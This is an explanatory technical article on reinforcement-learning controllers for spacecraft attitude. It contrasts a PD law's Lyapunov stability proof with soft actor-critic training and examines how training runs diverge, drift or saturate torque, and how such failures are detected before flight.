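# Learned controllers for spacecraft attitude: how they fail in closed loop and how the failures are found before flight

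## Attitude control, stability and soft actor-critic

Attitude control is the task of turning a spacecraft to a commanded orientation (its attitude) and holding it there against disturbances. Space telescopes need it to keep a star on the detector, and communications satellites need it to keep their antennas pointed at the Earth. For decades, engineers have written the controller by hand as a short formula. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do the job by reinforcement learning. A program tries torques in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the network to make the torques that received high rewards more likely. The trained network, called a policy, takes in measurements of attitude and rotation and outputs torque commands. Engineers then need a way to tell whether a policy that has learned to point a satellite in simulation will spin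 up the real one.

A page of algebra answers a good part of that question for a hand-written formula. Engineers still want learned controllers because such formulas suit spacecraft with known mass properties and working actuators. *Safe Capturing and Stabilizing of Diverse Debris Objects* (Retagne, 2023) trains networks for a satellite that has just grasped a piece of debris of unknown inertia, and *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues, 2025) trains them for satellites with a failed actuator. Classical controllers also take long to design and tune, according to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which describes a learned controller that flew on the small satellite InnoCube.

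### Rotation, torque and the actuators

Any orientation differs from a reference orientation by a single rotation, through some angle θ about some axis n. A quaternion packs the angle and the axis into four numbers, a scalar η and a vector ε:

q = (η, ε), with η = cos(θ/2) and ε = n sin(θ/2)

The four numbers form a vector of unit length, so η² + ε·ε = 1. If the commanded attitude is the reference, q measures the pointing error. On target, η is 1 and ε is zero. At 60 degrees from the target, η is about 0.87 and ε has length 0.5. If θ grows by a full turn, η and ε both change sign, but the craft returns to the same attitude. So q and −q describe the same attitude, and the target corresponds to both η = 1 and η = −1, which causes real trouble for controllers.

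Two equations govern the motion. The first is the quaternion kinematics, which relates the change of attitude to the rotation rate:

q̇ = ½ q ⊗ (0, ω)

The dot means rate of change, ω is the angular velocity (three components in radians per second, along axes fixed to the craft), and ⊗ is quaternion multiplication. Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, in *Robust Global Asymptotic Attitude Stabilization of a Rigid Body*, split it into its parts, η̇ = −½ ε·ω and ε̇ = ½(ηω + ε × ω), and the first of these does most of the work in the stability proof below. The second equation is Euler's equation for a rotating rigid body:

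Jω̇ = −ω × (Jω) + τ

Here τ is the control torque in newton-metres and J is the inertia matrix, a 3 × 3 matrix in kg·m² that describes how the craft's mass is distributed about its three axes and therefore how hard it is to turn. The term ω × (Jω) couples the axes, so a craft turning about two of them at once generally starts to accelerate about the third even with no torque applied. This term and the multiplication in the kinematics make the problem nonlinear, so a controller that works for small errors may not work for large ones.

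The torque usually comes from reaction wheels, flywheels that electric motors spin inside the spacecraft. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, conservation of angular momentum turns the craft in the other. Each wheel has a torque limit and a momentum limit. If a wheel keeps applying torque in one direction, it reaches its momentum limit at top speed and can give no more torque in that direction until another actuator removes the stored momentum. In Retagne's simulated 330 kg satellite, each wheel delivers up to 0.2 N·m and may not exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute. InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg, and its wheels deliver 2 mN·m each and store 30 mN·m·s.

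At full torque, an InnoCube wheel goes from rest to its momentum limit in 15 seconds. If a policy held one wheel's command at full torque for that long, it would leave the satellite turning at about 40 degrees per second about one of its two broad axes, or about 175 degrees per second about its long axis, where the inertia is less than a quarter as large. These rates are calculated from the inertia that Djebko and colleagues list for the satellite.

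InnoCube also carries magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Each produces a magnetic moment of up to about 0.35 A·m². In a field of 40 microtesla, typical of low orbit, that gives a torque of up to about 0.014 mN·m, less than a hundredth of what a wheel can produce, and none along the field line. The wheels therefore do the pointing, while the magnetorquers slow a tumbling craft and drain momentum from the wheels. At that torque, draining one full wheel takes more than half an hour even when the field points the right way.

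### What "stable" means

In a closed loop, sensors measure the spacecraft's motion, the controller turns the measurements into a torque, and the torque changes the motion. Stability is a property of the whole loop and cannot be determined from the controller alone, since the same torque rule may hold one spacecraft steady and make another shake.

Mayhew and colleagues state control theory's definitions of stability in a form that fits attitude. The target state, in which the craft is at rest at the desired attitude, is *stable* if, for every tolerance, however tight, the craft never leaves that tolerance when it starts close enough to the target. The target is *attractive* if the craft converges to it from all starting states in some neighbourhood, and *asymptotically stable* if it is both stable and attractive. The *region of attraction*, which Mayhew and colleagues call the "basin", is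 the set of all starting states from which the craft converges to the target. An asymptotically stable target is *globally* so if this region contains every possible state.

Stability and attraction are separate properties. If a controller's torque always pulls the craft towards the target like a spring, and there is no friction, the craft swings back and forth forever with the same amplitude. The motion is stable because a small disturbance stays small, but the disturbance never dies out, so the target doesn't attract the craft. Another controller may always bring the craft to the target eventually, but turn it through almost a full rotation first, even when it starts only a fraction of a degree off. This is attraction without stability, because starting closer to the target doesn't keep the error below a half-turn along the way.

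Without a controller, even a slight push sets a craft at rest on its target rotating, and nothing stops it or brings it back. Any stability therefore has to come from feedback. A stabilising feedback law is a rule from state to torque that keeps the craft near its target and returns it there after a disturbance.

### A feedback law with a proof

The standard example adds a damper to the spring:

τ = −cε − Kω

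The number c is positive, and K is a symmetric matrix for which ω·Kω is positive whenever the craft is turning. The first term pulls the craft back in proportion to the attitude error, and the second resists rotation. Engineers call this proportional-derivative (PD) control because rotation is the rate of change, or derivative, of attitude.

To prove that the law stabilises, take the function

V = 2c(1 − η) + ½ ω·Jω

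The first part of V behaves like the energy in a spring, rising with the angle from zero at η = 1 to 4c at η = −1. The second part is the craft's kinetic energy. V is therefore zero when the craft is at rest on the target and positive in every other state. A function like this, whose steady decrease proves stability, is called a Lyapunov function.

Now follow V along the motion. Since η̇ = −½ ε·ω, the spring part changes at the rate cε·ω. The kinetic part changes at the rate ω·Jω̇, and Euler's equation reduces that to ω·τ, because the coupling term ω × (Jω) is perpendicular to ω and does no work. Add the two and insert the control law:

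V̇ = ω·(cε + τ) = −ω·Kω

The right-hand side is never positive, so V never rises. If the craft starts near the target attitude and rotating slowly, V starts small and stays small. The craft therefore stays near the target and keeps rotating slowly, which is stability as defined above.

V̇ is also zero whenever the craft is not turning, wherever it points, so a proof of convergence must rule out its coming to rest in the wrong attitude. At rest the damper contributes nothing and the torque is −cε, which sets the craft moving again unless ε is zero. By LaSalle's invariance principle, every motion tends to a state with ω = 0 and ε = 0, where η is 1 or −1. Because V cannot rise, any motion that starts with V below 4c can only end at η = 1. A craft that starts from rest therefore ends at η = 1 unless it starts at η = −1, even if it initially points the opposite way.

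The exception is η = −1, which represents the same target attitude as η = 1. There, V is at its maximum for a craft at rest, and a small push sends the craft through almost a full turn to reach η = 1. InnoCube's own PD law includes the sign of η in its first term so that the craft takes the shorter way. Mayhew and colleagues cite a theorem that no continuous feedback law can make a single attitude globally asymptotically stable, because there is always some starting state from which the craft fails to converge. A continuous law can achieve at most "almost global" stability. The usual neural networks compute continuous functions, so any such network that assigns one torque to each attitude and rate has the same limit, however long it trains.

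*The attitude control problem* (Wen and Kreutz-Delgado, 1991) derived a family of PD laws of this type from an energy-like function, and *Linear Stability Analysis of a Constant Quaternion Difference Attitude Controller* (2025) still cites it as an example of an (almost) globally stable controller. *Three-Axis Stabilization of Spacecraft Using Parameter-Independent Nonlinear Quaternion Feedback* (Joshi and Kelkar, 1994) gave a similar proof for a related law and stressed that the result requires no knowledge of the inertia. The proof above doesn't require it either, because although J appears in V, the argument doesn't depend on its value.

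This somewhat weakens the argument for learned controllers. On paper, unknown inertia after a capture does not by itself make a PD law unstable, but it does degrade the response. InnoCube's gains are 3.99 × 10⁻³ for the attitude term and 1.49 × 10⁻² for the rate term. For small errors about a broad axis, they give a well-damped return that overshoots the target by about 1 per cent. If the satellite captured an object that raised its inertia tenfold, the same gains would still bring it to the target, but it would overshoot by about 44 per cent and oscillate before settling. An engineer who knew the new inertia would choose new gains. The case for learning rests more on the value of a controller that could adapt without being given the new inertia than on any failure of the classical proof.

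The proof assumes perfect measurements, torque that responds without delay, and wheels that deliver whatever torque the law commands. On InnoCube the third assumption fails early. The attitude term alone commands 2 mN·m, the wheel's limit, when the craft is 60 degrees off target about a broad axis, and twice that at 180 degrees. The control loop also runs only once per second. So even the classical controller does not exactly meet the theorem's conditions, and engineers rely on simulation and margin to cover the gap. The theorem still gives them a definite starting point, with a control law, a function, and a short list of the conditions under which the function must decrease.

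### Soft actor-critic step by step

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is another way to learn a controller. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm. Later that year, a larger team simplified it and made it tune one of its own settings, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). The description and default settings here come from that second version.

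The raw material is the *transition*, a record of one time step. The simulator is in a state s (for a satellite: attitude error, angular velocity, perhaps the wheel speeds). The policy picks an action a, here a torque for each axis. The simulator moves on to the next state s′ and returns a reward r. The reward is the designer's only means of stating what the craft should do. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Offpolicy Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical one:

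r = −[10(1 − η²) + |ω|² + 0.1|τ|²]

The reward penalizes pointing error, rotation and torque, and reaches its maximum of zero when the spacecraft is on target, not rotating and applying no torque. Because η is squared, the penalty is the same for q and −q.

Each transition goes into a *replay buffer*, which holds up to a million. The networks learn from random batches of 256 transitions drawn from the buffer. This is called off-policy learning because the batches include transitions collected by older, less effective policies as well as recent ones. Each transition can be used in many updates, which greatly reduces the simulation needed.

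The policy is trained to achieve a high sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *k* steps ahead is weighted by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number just below 1. The default is 0.99. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no natural end, and it makes the learning problem easier.

That sum isn't known in advance, so SAC trains a network to estimate it. The *critic* Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the craft is in state s, receives torque a, and afterwards follows the current policy. SAC trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, from different random starting weights, and uses the lower estimate. This reduces bias, because a policy trained to choose actions with high estimates tends to choose those that a critic overestimates, and two separately trained critics seldom overestimate the same action by the same amount. Haarnoja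 and colleagues found that a single critic could suffice even for a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, but that two made training much faster. The use of two critics comes from TD3, a related algorithm without the randomness bonus described below. Stable-Baselines3's *SAC*, the implementation that Liu and colleagues ran, also uses two.

For every transition in a batch, the algorithm computes a *target value* and moves both critics towards it:

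y = r + γ [ min( Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′) ) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

The current value equals the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The action a′ is a fresh sample from the current policy in the next state, not an action from the buffer. The update then adjusts each critic's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.

The bars over Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ mark the *target networks*, which are lagging copies of the two critics. If the critics supplied their own targets directly, every correction would also shift the target, and errors could feed back into the targets and grow. SAC therefore computes the targets from the copies, and after every update it moves each copy's weights 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic's current weights. The copies lag by about two hundred updates, which keeps the targets nearly stationary.

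The last term of the target makes the method "soft". π(a′|s′) is the probability density with which the policy chooses a′ in state s′, and the average of −log π over the policy's choices is its *entropy*, a measure of how random those choices are. SAC adds the entropy to the reward, weighted by a coefficient α called the temperature. This keeps the policy trying varied torques instead of settling early on the first that works tolerably. This version adjusts α automatically, raising it when the entropy is below a set target and lowering it when the entropy is above. The usual target is the negative of the number of action dimensions, which is −3 for three wheels.

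Then comes the policy, or *actor*. For a given state its network puts out the mean and the spread of a bell curve for each torque axis. The algorithm draws a random number from each curve and passes it through the function tanh, which squashes any number into the interval from −1 to 1. Multiplied by the wheel's maximum torque, the result is a command that can never exceed the limit. A large output from the network simply lands very close to the limit, where tanh is almost flat. Training changes the policy's weights so as to make the following quantity small:

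L(π) = E[ α log π(a|s) − min( Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) ) ]

E stands for the average over states s drawn from the buffer and actions a drawn from the policy. Minimizing L trains the policy to choose torques that the critics rate highly while keeping its choices random, with the temperature setting how much that randomness is worth. The slope of the critics' ratings with respect to the action gives the direction in which to change the torque. The policy learns nothing directly from the spacecraft in this step, so if the critics misjudge some region of states, the policy learns their mistake.

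These steps repeat for some hundreds of thousands of simulated time steps, typically with one round of updates per time step. After training, the controller uses the mean action instead of sampling at random. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC this way, and OpenAI Spinning Up's guide *Soft Actor-Critic* does the same because the mean action tends to perform better than sampling. This also suits a satellite, where random variation in the control commands is undesirable. But the controller that flies then differs slightly from the one in training, because the random policy gathered the data and the critics estimated that policy's value. The stability that matters in flight is that of the closed loop without the randomness.

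### What the training leaves untested

Both approaches produce a rule that maps state to torque. The PD law comes with a function V and a proof that V decreases. SAC comes with two critics, which are also functions of the state and measure how good it is, but they don't provide the same kind of evidence. Neither does the convergence theorem that Haarnoja and colleagues prove, nor their description of the algorithm as very stable.

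*Soft Actor-Critic* uses "stable" to mean that training runs with different random seeds end with similar rewards, not that the spacecraft is stable. Its convergence theorem covers an idealised version of SAC with a finite set of actions, which evaluates each policy exactly before improving it. That version converges to the policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy in its class. The theorem does not carry over to the neural-network version, which replaces both exact steps with small gradient steps on approximations. Even where the theorem holds, it describes a sequence of policies approaching the best one, not the motion of the spacecraft. Whether the best policy makes the craft approach its target depends on the reward, the discount and the class of policies.

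The discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get in training. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and one 500 steps ahead keeps less than 1 per cent. The length of a step in seconds depends on the simulator. Liu and colleagues used steps of 0.02 seconds, so events ten seconds away hardly count. Retagne used the same γ with steps of 10 seconds, so the final reward of a ten-minute episode keeps more than half its weight. A policy trained with Liu and colleagues' settings would therefore be penalized very little for a slow loss of attitude that takes minutes to show.

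An unstable closed loop can still have an acceptable value. Suppose the penalty at each step is the square of the error, and the error grows by 0.4 per cent per step. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the error grows more than sevenfold every ten seconds, so the loop is unstable. The squared error grows by about 0.8 per cent per step, but the discount reduces its weight by 1 per cent per step, so the discounted sum is finite. Value is an even weaker test of stability for attitude, because the error cannot exceed half a turn. Under the reward of Liu and colleagues, a spacecraft that has lost its target altogether is penalised at most 10 points per step for pointing.

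SAC still tends to favour stability, because a reward that penalises error favours policies that remove it, and a good critic will usually rank a stabilising policy above a drifting one. But this preference acts only on average over the states in the buffer, which are those that the policy and its predecessors visited from the starting states the designer chose. A state outside the buffer has no weight in either formula, so the network can only extrapolate there. A region of attraction, by contrast, requires the controller to converge from every starting state inside it, so even a small group of states where it fails is enough to disprove a claimed region.

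A PD law commands zero torque at the target by construction. SAC's objective does not force a network to do this, and if even a small torque remains there, the target is not an equilibrium of the closed loop. SAC also does not find the closed loop's equilibria or check that an energy-like function decreases, and the reward and critic loss recorded during training do not measure stability. In one of Liu and colleagues' SAC runs, the critic loss was small by the end, while the simulated spacecraft drifted away from its target with the torque command close to its limit.

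## Training runs that produce no stabilising controller

Liu and colleagues describe three training runs, all with SAC on the same simulated spacecraft. One ended in drift. In another, the policy brought the craft to its target and held it there. In the third, the critic's weights kept growing and the craft was never under control.

The evidence is limited to three runs, tested for only ten seconds from a single starting state, and the two that failed used settings far outside normal practice. But the runs are easy to compare because they share a spacecraft and a reward. Larger studies of other control tasks help to show which features of these runs are general.

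### One spacecraft, two sets of settings

The simulator treats a servicing satellite and the piece of debris it has captured as one rigid body, with inertia of 3, 2 and 1 kg·m² about its three axes. The controller can apply up to 5 N·m about each axis. The craft starts about 20 degrees off target (0.2 radians about each axis), turning at about 14 degrees per second. Training lasted 200,000 steps of 0.02 seconds, a little over an hour of simulated flight. Liu and colleagues then ran each trained policy once for 500 steps, with its randomness turned off.

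The task is easy, since full torque would stop the initial rotation within a tenth of a second and a PD law with modest gains would bring the craft to its target. The reward doesn't appear to be the cause of the failure either. Liu (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning for Post-Capture Control in Space Debris Removal*, a dissertation that contains a revised version of the study, explains that the reward weights keep the terms for pointing, rotation and torque comparable in size during normal motion, with pointing dominant. Preliminary simulations with these weights gave stable learning. According to the dissertation, the inertia is "unknown" only in the sense that the simulator never passes it to the networks. Its value never changes, so the policy can fit itself to this one craft.

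The converged run used the default settings of Stable-Baselines3. For the failing runs, Liu and colleagues changed seven settings at once:

| Setting | Converged run | Failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| Replay buffer, in transitions | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Batch size | 256 | 16 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Target update coefficient τ | 0.005 | 0.999 |
| Temperature α | automatic | fixed at 0.001 |
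| Updates per time step | 1 | 10 |

Stable-Baselines3 trains SAC with the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, whatever the size of the gradient. In a layer with 256 inputs, the weights start between about −0.06 and 0.06. A step of 0.0003 changes such a weight slightly, but a step of 0.2 can move it three times as far from zero as the largest starting weight, and the next update may reverse the change. A critic can hardly settle into a good fit when its weights move in steps this large.

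A buffer of 500 transitions holds the last ten seconds of flight. In the converged run the buffer never filled up, so the critic kept learning from everything the craft had done. In the failing runs, ten seconds of tumbling are enough to replace every transition near the target, and after that the critic has no data on good control. The smaller batch adds noise because an average over 16 transitions fluctuates about four times as much as one over 256.

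The coefficient τ sets how far the target networks lag behind the critics. At 0.999 there is almost no lag, so an error in a critic's estimate enters the next target.

Such errors accumulate more when γ is higher. If every target is too high by 1, the estimates end up too high by 100 when γ is 0.99 and by 1,000 when it is 0.999. Apart from this effect, the higher γ would be a sensible choice for a spacecraft, because a penalty 20 seconds ahead would still keep 37 per cent of its weight.

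With the temperature fixed at 0.001, the policy gets almost no reward for varying its torques. The buffer then holds fewer alternatives to the policy's current choices, and the critic has to extrapolate to untried torques. With ten updates per time step, the weights change ten times between new measurements.

Because all seven settings changed together, the experiment can't show which of them broke the training. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 runs of 40,000 steps in which SAC was trained on a simulated two-legged walker. The networks were as wide as the Delft ones and were updated 16 times per step, with the usual learning rate, γ and τ. No critic diverged, so ten updates per step are probably not enough to cause the trouble by themselves, at least on that task. The learning rate and the missing lag seem more likely causes. No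 engineer would choose a learning rate of 0.2 for a real controller, so the two failures show what can go wrong in SAC but not how often it does at ordinary settings.

### The critic runs away

In the run where the critic's weights kept growing, the pointing error increased from the start of the final test, the rotation did not die away, and the torques never formed a stabilising pattern. During training, the critic loss climbed to very large values and the reward showed no lasting improvement. Liu and colleagues also tracked the norm of each network's weights, which is the length of the vector containing all of them. The critic's norm rose almost without interruption to far above its level in the converged run, while the actor's rose more slowly and levelled off.

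The norm of the weights measures their distance from zero but not the direction in which they move. To find that direction, Liu and colleagues saved the critic's weights at intervals and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the saved weights vary most, then the perpendicular direction with most of the remaining variance, and so on. In the runaway critic, the first direction accounted for 96.5 per cent of the variance.

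A random walk with no preferred direction, in a space with thousands of dimensions, puts about 61 per cent of its variance on its first principal component and 15 per cent on its second. The converged run was not far off, with 71.3 and 14.3 per cent, so a dominant first component is normal. But the runaway critic had 96.5 per cent on its first component, close to the 100 per cent of a straight line, which means it moved in nearly one direction throughout training. Liu and colleagues rightly value this finding because it can't be seen from the norm alone. It adds little as an alarm, however, since the loss and the norm had already exposed the failure, and the analysis used weights from the entire run.

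A critic's estimates can diverge because its errors feed back through its training targets, and overestimation often starts the process. Suppose ten torques are equally good and the critic's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 too high on average, and the policy is trained to favour that torque. The inflated estimate then goes into the targets.

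*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives how uncertainty in the critic leads to overestimation with the soft targets that SAC uses, under a mild assumption about how the critic's errors are distributed. It gives an upper bound on the overestimation and concludes that lowering the target by an amount that depends on the variance is enough to control it. SAC's rule of taking the lower of two critics' estimates is a cruder correction of the same kind. It can miss errors in the targets, because both critics learn from the same targets and such errors push both estimates in the same direction.

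Bu and colleagues studied the runaway on a much larger scale, in 612 runs of SAC and the related algorithm TD3 on simulated walking and running robots. Most of their networks were 2,048 units wide, eight times the width of the Delft ones, and lacked the normalisation layers that usually stabilise networks of that size. They stopped a run when the critic loss passed 10⁸ or the average size of the critic's estimates, |Q|, passed 10⁶. On the two-legged walker, with four updates per step, 31 of 64 SAC runs reached one of these limits within 80,000 steps. The 64 runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and every later random draw.

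The growth of |Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000 gave an early warning of failure. In paired comparisons of walker runs, the run whose |Q| had grown faster hit the limit sooner in 78 per cent of cases. For a four-legged robot the figure was 98 per cent. At step 15,000, |Q| in the runs that later failed was typically still a hundredth of the value at which they stopped. This check takes little extra computation, because the training program computes |Q| anyway. The share of "dormant" units, those that output almost nothing, is a more familiar warning sign, but it predicted these failures no better than chance, and some critics with more than three quarters of their units dormant went on learning.

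The warning was no better than chance for TD3, and an engineer must recalibrate the threshold for each task and each set of settings. High |Q| values can also fall again. Four runs of the four-legged robot continued to 200,000 steps without being stopped, and in each, |Q| peaked in the thousands or tens of thousands and then fell more than tenfold.

Preventing the divergence did not produce a better controller either. When Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic, none of 32 walker runs diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without it. But in the pairs of runs where neither version diverged, the controller trained with the normalised critic earned about a third of the reward of the one trained without normalisation.

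A simpler check, which needs no forecast, compares the critic's value estimates with the highest value the reward allows. Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, designed a reward that never exceeds 1 per step. With γ at 0.99, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and they compare the learned value with this ceiling during training. The Delft reward is never positive, and the entropy bonus at a fixed temperature of 0.001 can add at most about 2, so the ceiling there is about 2. If the log of a failing run had shown a value of 50 for some state, that would have been enough to prove the critic wrong. The check cannot detect wrong estimates that are within the possible range.

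### The critic settles and the craft drifts

Liu and colleagues list the same altered settings for the run whose critic loss settled as for the other failed run. The two failures therefore most likely look so different because of chance differences in starting weights, sampled torques and batches. In the run that settled, the critic loss jumped to high peaks at around 30,000 and 100,000 steps, then fell to a relatively small value. In the test, the pointing error grew and the craft drifted about its third axis. The torque command stayed near its limit for long stretches, which can perpetuate itself because tanh is almost flat there.

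A good critic can come with a useless controller, because the critic loss only measures how well the critic agrees with its own targets. Those targets describe the current policy, so an accurate estimate of a bad policy has a small loss.

In an extreme case, the craft has lost its target and every step gives a reward of −10. With γ at 0.999, a critic that outputs −10,000 for every state and torque has zero loss, because it satisfies its targets exactly: −10 + 0.999 × (−10,000) = −10,000. But it rates all torques alike, so the policy can't use it to improve. A buffer that holds only the last ten seconds makes a similar result more likely, because if the craft fails in the same way for ten seconds, the critic has only that failure to fit.

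The reward was more informative than the final critic loss, which on its own would have led an engineer to accept this run. Holding one axis at full torque incurs a penalty of 2.5 points per step, about eight times the penalty for the initial pointing error. The reward stayed poor throughout, with no clear upward trend, and an engineer watching it would have rejected both failing runs.

### The critic match loss landscape

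Liu and colleagues wanted to see what happens to the critic behind such curves. The ordinary critic loss is hard to compare across training, because the data, the policy and the targets all change while the critic learns. Their method freezes everything except the critic's weights and draws the loss as a surface:

1. Save the weights of one of the two critics at regular intervals, every 5,000 steps in the converged run.
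2. After training, take a fixed batch of transitions (64 in the converged run) and compute the target value y for each, using the final policy and temperature. These targets never change again.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the saved weights and keep the two leading directions, d₁ and d₂.
4. Lay a grid over the plane that these directions span, centred on the final weights w\*. At each grid point, load the corresponding weights into the critic and compute its average squared error against the frozen targets.
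5. Plot that error as height, and mark on the plane the path that the saved weights took.

The height of the surface at distances u and v from the centre is

L(u, v) = average over the batch of [ Q(s, a; w\* + u d₁ + v d₂) − y ]²

Liu and colleagues call this the critic match loss. A critic of this size has about 69,000 weights, and the picture shows the loss along only two directions in that weight space, chosen because the weights changed most along them.

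The surface for the converged run is a broad, smooth basin, and the path narrows into its low part. The runaway critic's surface is a long slope or ridge with no closed basin, and the path follows the ridge. Liu and colleagues redrew the plot with data and targets from 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and the critic moved in the same direction each time.

The drifting run's final surface has broad smooth regions with steep walls in some directions, and Liu and colleagues found it not fundamentally different from the converged run's. The two runs differ only in their paths. In the drifting run, the saved points lie close together at 20,000 steps. By 50,000 steps, after the first spike in the loss, they have split into clusters that are far apart and remain so.

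The evidence is not enough to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that these jumps in the critic's path caused the failure. If they saved the weights as often as in the converged run, consecutive points are 50,000 updates apart, and each update could move a weight by 0.2. Wide gaps between points would then not be evidence of a sudden jump. The jumps and the drift could also have a common cause, such as a saturated policy or a change in what the buffer contains. Liu and colleagues raise both possibilities but do not resolve them.

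To compare surfaces by number, they subtract the loss at the final weights and divide by the spread of the middle half of the values on the grid. Three measures follow:

- *Sharpness* is the highest normalised loss on a small circle around the final weights, here with a radius of 0.1.
- *Basin area* is the area of the plane in which the normalised loss stays below a threshold, here 0.25.
- *Local anisotropy* compares the steepest and flattest curvature at the final weights. It is the logarithm of their ratio κ.

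They computed these for the converged SAC run and for a failed run of action-dependent heuristic dynamic programming (ADHDP) on the spacecraft task. ADHDP is an older actor-critic method that learns from each measurement as it arrives, without a replay buffer or target networks.

| Measure | SAC, converged | ADHDP, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Basin area | 1,252 | no closed basin |
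| Local anisotropy, log κ | 3.72 | 10.39 |

If the logarithm is natural, SAC's surface curves about 41 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest, and ADHDP's about 33,000 times as strongly. The ADHDP surface also dips below zero, so the final weights were not at the lowest point of their slice.

One run used SAC and succeeded while the other used ADHDP and failed, so the gap between them could come from the algorithm or the outcome. The basin areas are also hard to compare, because normalising removes the scale of the loss but not the scale of the weights, and the SAC critic's weights had moved much further than the ADHDP critic's. Comparing a converged SAC run with the two failing ones would test the measures, but Liu and colleagues made that comparison only by eye.

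It is also unsettled whether high or low values of these measures are better. Here Liu and colleagues take high sharpness as the mark of a well-defined solution. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) interpret low sharpness as tolerance to disturbance in their separate study of ADHDP, *Visualizing critic match loss landscapes for interpretation of online reinforcement learning control*. In that study, the failing spacecraft run had a larger basin than a successful run on a simpler task.

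Liu and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limitation, that a smooth surface does not show that the controller works, and say its shape should not be used as a pass-or-fail test. The surface describes how well the critic fits one policy's targets on one batch of data. They add that the critic's fit is less closely tied to the craft's motion in SAC than in ADHDP, because of SAC's buffer, target networks, paired critics and entropy term.

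*XQC* (2025) measures curvature more fully. It tracks the eigenvalues of the critic's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, over five seeds while the algorithm learns to make a simulated dog trot, so the measurement does not depend on one plane or one run. Replacing the squared-error loss with a cross-entropy loss made the curvature much more even, and a critic that is easier to train should need less simulation. However, the paper's results concern learning speed, and they leave open whether the trained policy will hold a spacecraft on target.

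### Reward curves and random seeds

The reward curve was the better indicator in the Delft runs, but it can also miss problems. In Bu and colleagues' 64 walker runs, it gave no warning that the critic would diverge. The runs that later diverged had a median best reward of 486, against 424 for the runs that never hit the limit, and only one of the 64 ended with less than half of its best reward. In a longer run on another robot, by contrast, the reward fell from a best of 932 to −354 while |Q| rose to about 6,000, far too low to trigger the stop. It therefore makes sense to log both reward and |Q|.

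A good reward curve is also weak evidence because it covers only the training conditions. Fabisch and colleagues trained controllers for an atmospheric re-entry vehicle that steers with two flaps and a set of thrusters. They compared SAC, TD3 and two successors of TD3, with ten seeds each. The best of the four, MR.Q, earned more reward than an industry-standard conventional controller when every flight began at the same attitude. When the team shifted the starting attitude by 1 to 10 degrees, the learned controllers were considerably less stable than the conventional one. The team concluded that they could not guarantee stability without explicit tests, even close to the training conditions.

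In the converged Delft run, one policy recovered from one starting state in ten seconds. This result does not establish how large the region of attraction is or whether the craft would stay on target for an hour.

It is also a single run, and results can depend on the random seed. *SmallSatSim* (2026) compares SAC with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from fresh data, on simulated free-flying robots with thrusters. It uses five seeds per configuration and tests every finished policy on the same set of flights. All the PPO policies succeeded in every flight. The SAC policies trained without variation in the simulator succeeded on average in 88.0 per cent of the hardest flights, which combined changed starting states, weaker or stronger thrust, and disturbances. Training with varied thrust and disturbances raised this to 96.6 per cent. These failures occurred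 even though the SAC runs had finished training normally, with nothing like the altered Delft settings.

One successful training run is weak evidence of how often the same settings will work. If one seed in five produced a useless controller, a team that trained only once would miss the problem four times out of five. Bu and colleagues saw no divergence in 24 runs with standard-width networks, but even that result is compatible with a true divergence rate of up to about 14 per cent.

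Most teams respond by training several policies and keeping one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) uses a version of PPO to train ten agents with different seeds for each controller, which takes about 26 hours per batch, and keeps those with the highest reward. This is reasonable, since only one policy has to fly. But the published performance is then that of the best of ten, and the agents are chosen by reward, which failed to predict robustness for the re-entry vehicle.

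Fabisch and colleagues used a stricter rule to choose their final controllers. They saved a copy of the policy every 200,000 steps, flew the copies under 30 different combinations of mass, inertia and flap response, and kept the copy that did best in its worst flight. The last copy would often have been the wrong choice, because some runs became unstable after about four million steps. They then tested the chosen policies under 100 new combinations. The three policies trained with MR.Q alone completed 98 to 100 per cent of these flights, while the conventional controller completed 79 per cent.

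## Saturated and rapidly switching torque commands

In the drifting SAC run, the torque command stayed near its limit for long stretches, which amounts to a loss of feedback. Feedback requires the torque to change when the state changes. A PD law, for example, commands slightly more torque if the craft moves slightly further off target. At the limit, a small change in attitude or rotation rate does not change the command. The torque stays constant until the state has changed enough to bring the command off the limit.

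On InnoCube, two control steps at full torque are enough to push the satellite from rest past 20 degrees per second, the rate at which an on-board monitor switches the learned controller off. A wheel's full torque is 2 mN·m, and the satellite's inertia about its long axis is 0.00985 kg·m², so it accelerates about that axis at about 11.6 degrees per second squared. It reaches the monitor's limit in 1.7 seconds. After two one-second steps it is turning at 23 degrees per second and has rotated 23 degrees. Even if the policy then commands full torque the other way, the satellite needs two more seconds to stop and ends up about 46 degrees from where it started.

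### Torque limits and wheel-speed limits

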